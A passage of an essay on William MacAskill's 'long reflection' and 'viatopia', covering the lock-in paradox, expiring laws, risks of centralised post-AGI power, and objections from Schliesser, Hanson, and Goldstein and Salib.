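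He calls the result a morally exploratory world, in which people choose freely between societies and the best societies win out over time. Chinese history gives some support to the limits on dominance, since rival schools flourished when there was no empire. Schliesser adds that such diversity doesn't require constant war, and mentions Max Weber's view that it comes from an advanced division of labour.

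Free movement is a less reliable guide to moral quality than MacAskill suggests. It favors societies that appeal to people who can move. Farm animals can't emigrate, and a country with cheap meat might attract more migrants than one that had closed its factory farms.

### The lock-in paradox

A world with free speech and no dominant power would need rules to keep it that way, and a later government could repeal them. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

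How paradoxical this is depends on how permanent the rules must be. If they only had to be hard to change, they would be about as secure as Confucianism was under the Song dynasty, and a determined ruler could still abolish them. If nobody could ever change them, the people who wrote them would have fixed part of morality permanently, along with their own mistakes. For example, a permanent limit on population might stop an unusually good society from growing even if everyone wanted to join it.

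The rules would probably need a very high chance of lasting as long as the reflection does, while remaining open to change by broad agreement. Even that is demanding, since most constitutions are short-lived. But few of the rules need to be so secure. If a parliament adopts a bad voting system, the next one can replace it, whereas a single successful world conquest might never end. So the rule against conquest must hold every time, but ordinary laws can cover most other matters.

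MacAskill proposes in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, August 2025) that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps twenty years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after nineteen years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. The temporary nature of the first terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

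MacAskill thinks temporary commitments are especially suitable where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space. They are much less suitable for a rule against conquest. If each twenty-year renewal had a 2 percent chance of failing, the rule would have only about a 36 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. MacAskill also warns that people might put enormous resources into competing for influence before each renewal. The expiry dates would need protection too, since a government that liked a law could vote to make it permanent, so temporary commitments reduce the paradox but don't remove it.

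### From the long reflection to viatopia

By 2025 MacAskill was writing less about a pause of many centuries and more about who will hold power when AGI arrives. *How to Make the Future Better* lists many possible actions, though he warns that many may be misguided or even harmful. He wants to prevent coups that use AI and to stop any single country from dominating the rest, even a democracy, because democracies might become autocratic once the economy and the army no longer need human labour. Several countries could develop AGI jointly, or American allies could make a larger share of advanced chips, which would give them bargaining power. He also suggests delaying large-scale claims to resources in space.

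A footnote to Forethought's essay gives an argument for centralised power. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the factors are independent, perhaps because different people decide each one, the average value is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If one ruler does equally well or badly on all five, it is 1/6. That is more than five times as high, even though the average for each factor is the same, because a single ruler sometimes does well on all five at once. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but distrusts it because centralised power has a terrible record. In this model, the ruler could do somewhat worse on each factor and still produce a better future on average. But the model values the worst possible future at 0, and a sadistic dictator could create one much worse than nothing.

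In January 2026 he replaced the long reflection with a broader goal, which he calls viatopia. A viatopia is an intermediate society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows that a good education will help. A viatopia would have things useful for almost any purpose, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible and organise debate so that better arguments tend to win.

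MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism would give too little guidance if superintelligent AI caused many huge problems at once.

The long reflection is now only one possible form of viatopia. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an annotated version of the essay, MacAskill (2026) says that reflection might not take long in calendar time if superintelligent AI did much of the thinking. He also says that a viatopia must have at least half the expected value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

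One reader of that version, Wei Dai, replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. They would have to agree on how to judge arguments before they could design debates that favour the better ones. This is a serious difficulty, but people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that both sides should be free to speak and that someone should check the facts.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) want markets and democracy to govern even the far future. In *Liberalism Forever*, they object to the threshold of one half in MacAskill's definition of viatopia. Suppose a small group could seize power with a 20 percent chance of creating a society worth 50 percent of the maximum, while keeping democracy would certainly produce one worth 45 percent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 percent, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. MacAskill can reply that his definition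 describes a kind of society and doesn't imply that anyone should gamble on reaching it. But if people should simply choose the plan with the highest expected value, it isn't clear what the threshold adds.

### Could a power that protects reflection fix values itself?

Hanson's main objection to these policies is that any power strong enough to enforce a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could also fix everyone's values. He accepts that competition might eventually make values converge, but guesses that this would happen much faster under central regulation. He complains that MacAskill's book doesn't even consider the risk.

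*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his earlier argument that a long reflection might never end. Many small choices by many people add up, within decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going.

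Goldstein and Salib also suspect that a long reflection would be illiberal. At 3 percent annual growth, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after two centuries, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before changes that large would have to stop growing. If growth could continue, they wonder what would be new about a long reflection, since liberal societies have been debating their values for centuries.

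Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and the best reply to him starts there. MacAskill's later proposals mostly fit that description. Delaying claims to distant star systems wouldn't stop anyone on Earth from inventing things, trading or changing their religion, and if AI made reflection quick, the delay might end before people got used to it. Several countries could also share enforcement instead of leaving it to a single body. Each could have the means to block a violation, much as courts and elections limit a government within one country.

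This reply works for a short and narrow pause, but not for the centuries of reflection that MacAskill recommended in 2022. He also thinks that if AI improves itself fast enough, whoever controls the first superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. If he is right, the danger Hanson describes would exist even without a long reflection, and limits on that power would be urgent. Hanson doubts that any one project will get so far ahead, so he has less reason to accept new central powers as a precaution.

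### Who has the authority to decide?

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser objects to the word "we" in MacAskill's advice that "we should push towards" open-minded values. He argues that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's partial legislator without the consent of the living or the unborn. He grants that MacAskill means well and proposes nothing illegal.

Schliesser's objection is partly about conscience. He borrows from political theorist Chandran Kukathas the idea that people have a basic interest in not being forced to take part in ends they find repugnant. MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values so that moral progress can continue. Schliesser thinks real pluralism also means tolerating closed-minded people who want no moral exploration. He expects them to resist, and mentions MacAskill's views on human enhancement as something many would find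 repugnant.

MacAskill could answer that reformers rarely begin with a mandate. Nobody authorised Clarkson's committee to speak for Britain, and it had to win support through petitions and Parliament. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends similarly cooperative methods, such as arguing in public and empowering other people. It also advises readers to be sceptical that they would use power well.

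Our lack of authority over future people is also a good reason to keep choices reversible. They can't consent to anything we do now, but they will at least be able to refuse laws that lapse unless renewed.

This is a good defence of persuasion, but enforced rules are harder to justify. A religious community might want to bind its descendants to its faith forever, and a rule against lock-in could forbid that. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities live by their own ideals, anyone may leave, and none may impose its ideals on the others. That would accommodate most closed-minded communities, but parents who believe that leaving the faith means damnation won't regard a guaranteed right to leave as neutral. British abolitionists overruled the slave-owners through an Act of Parliament, but no world parliament exists to pass a rule against lock-in, so such a rule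 would need the consent of the governments powerful enough to break it.
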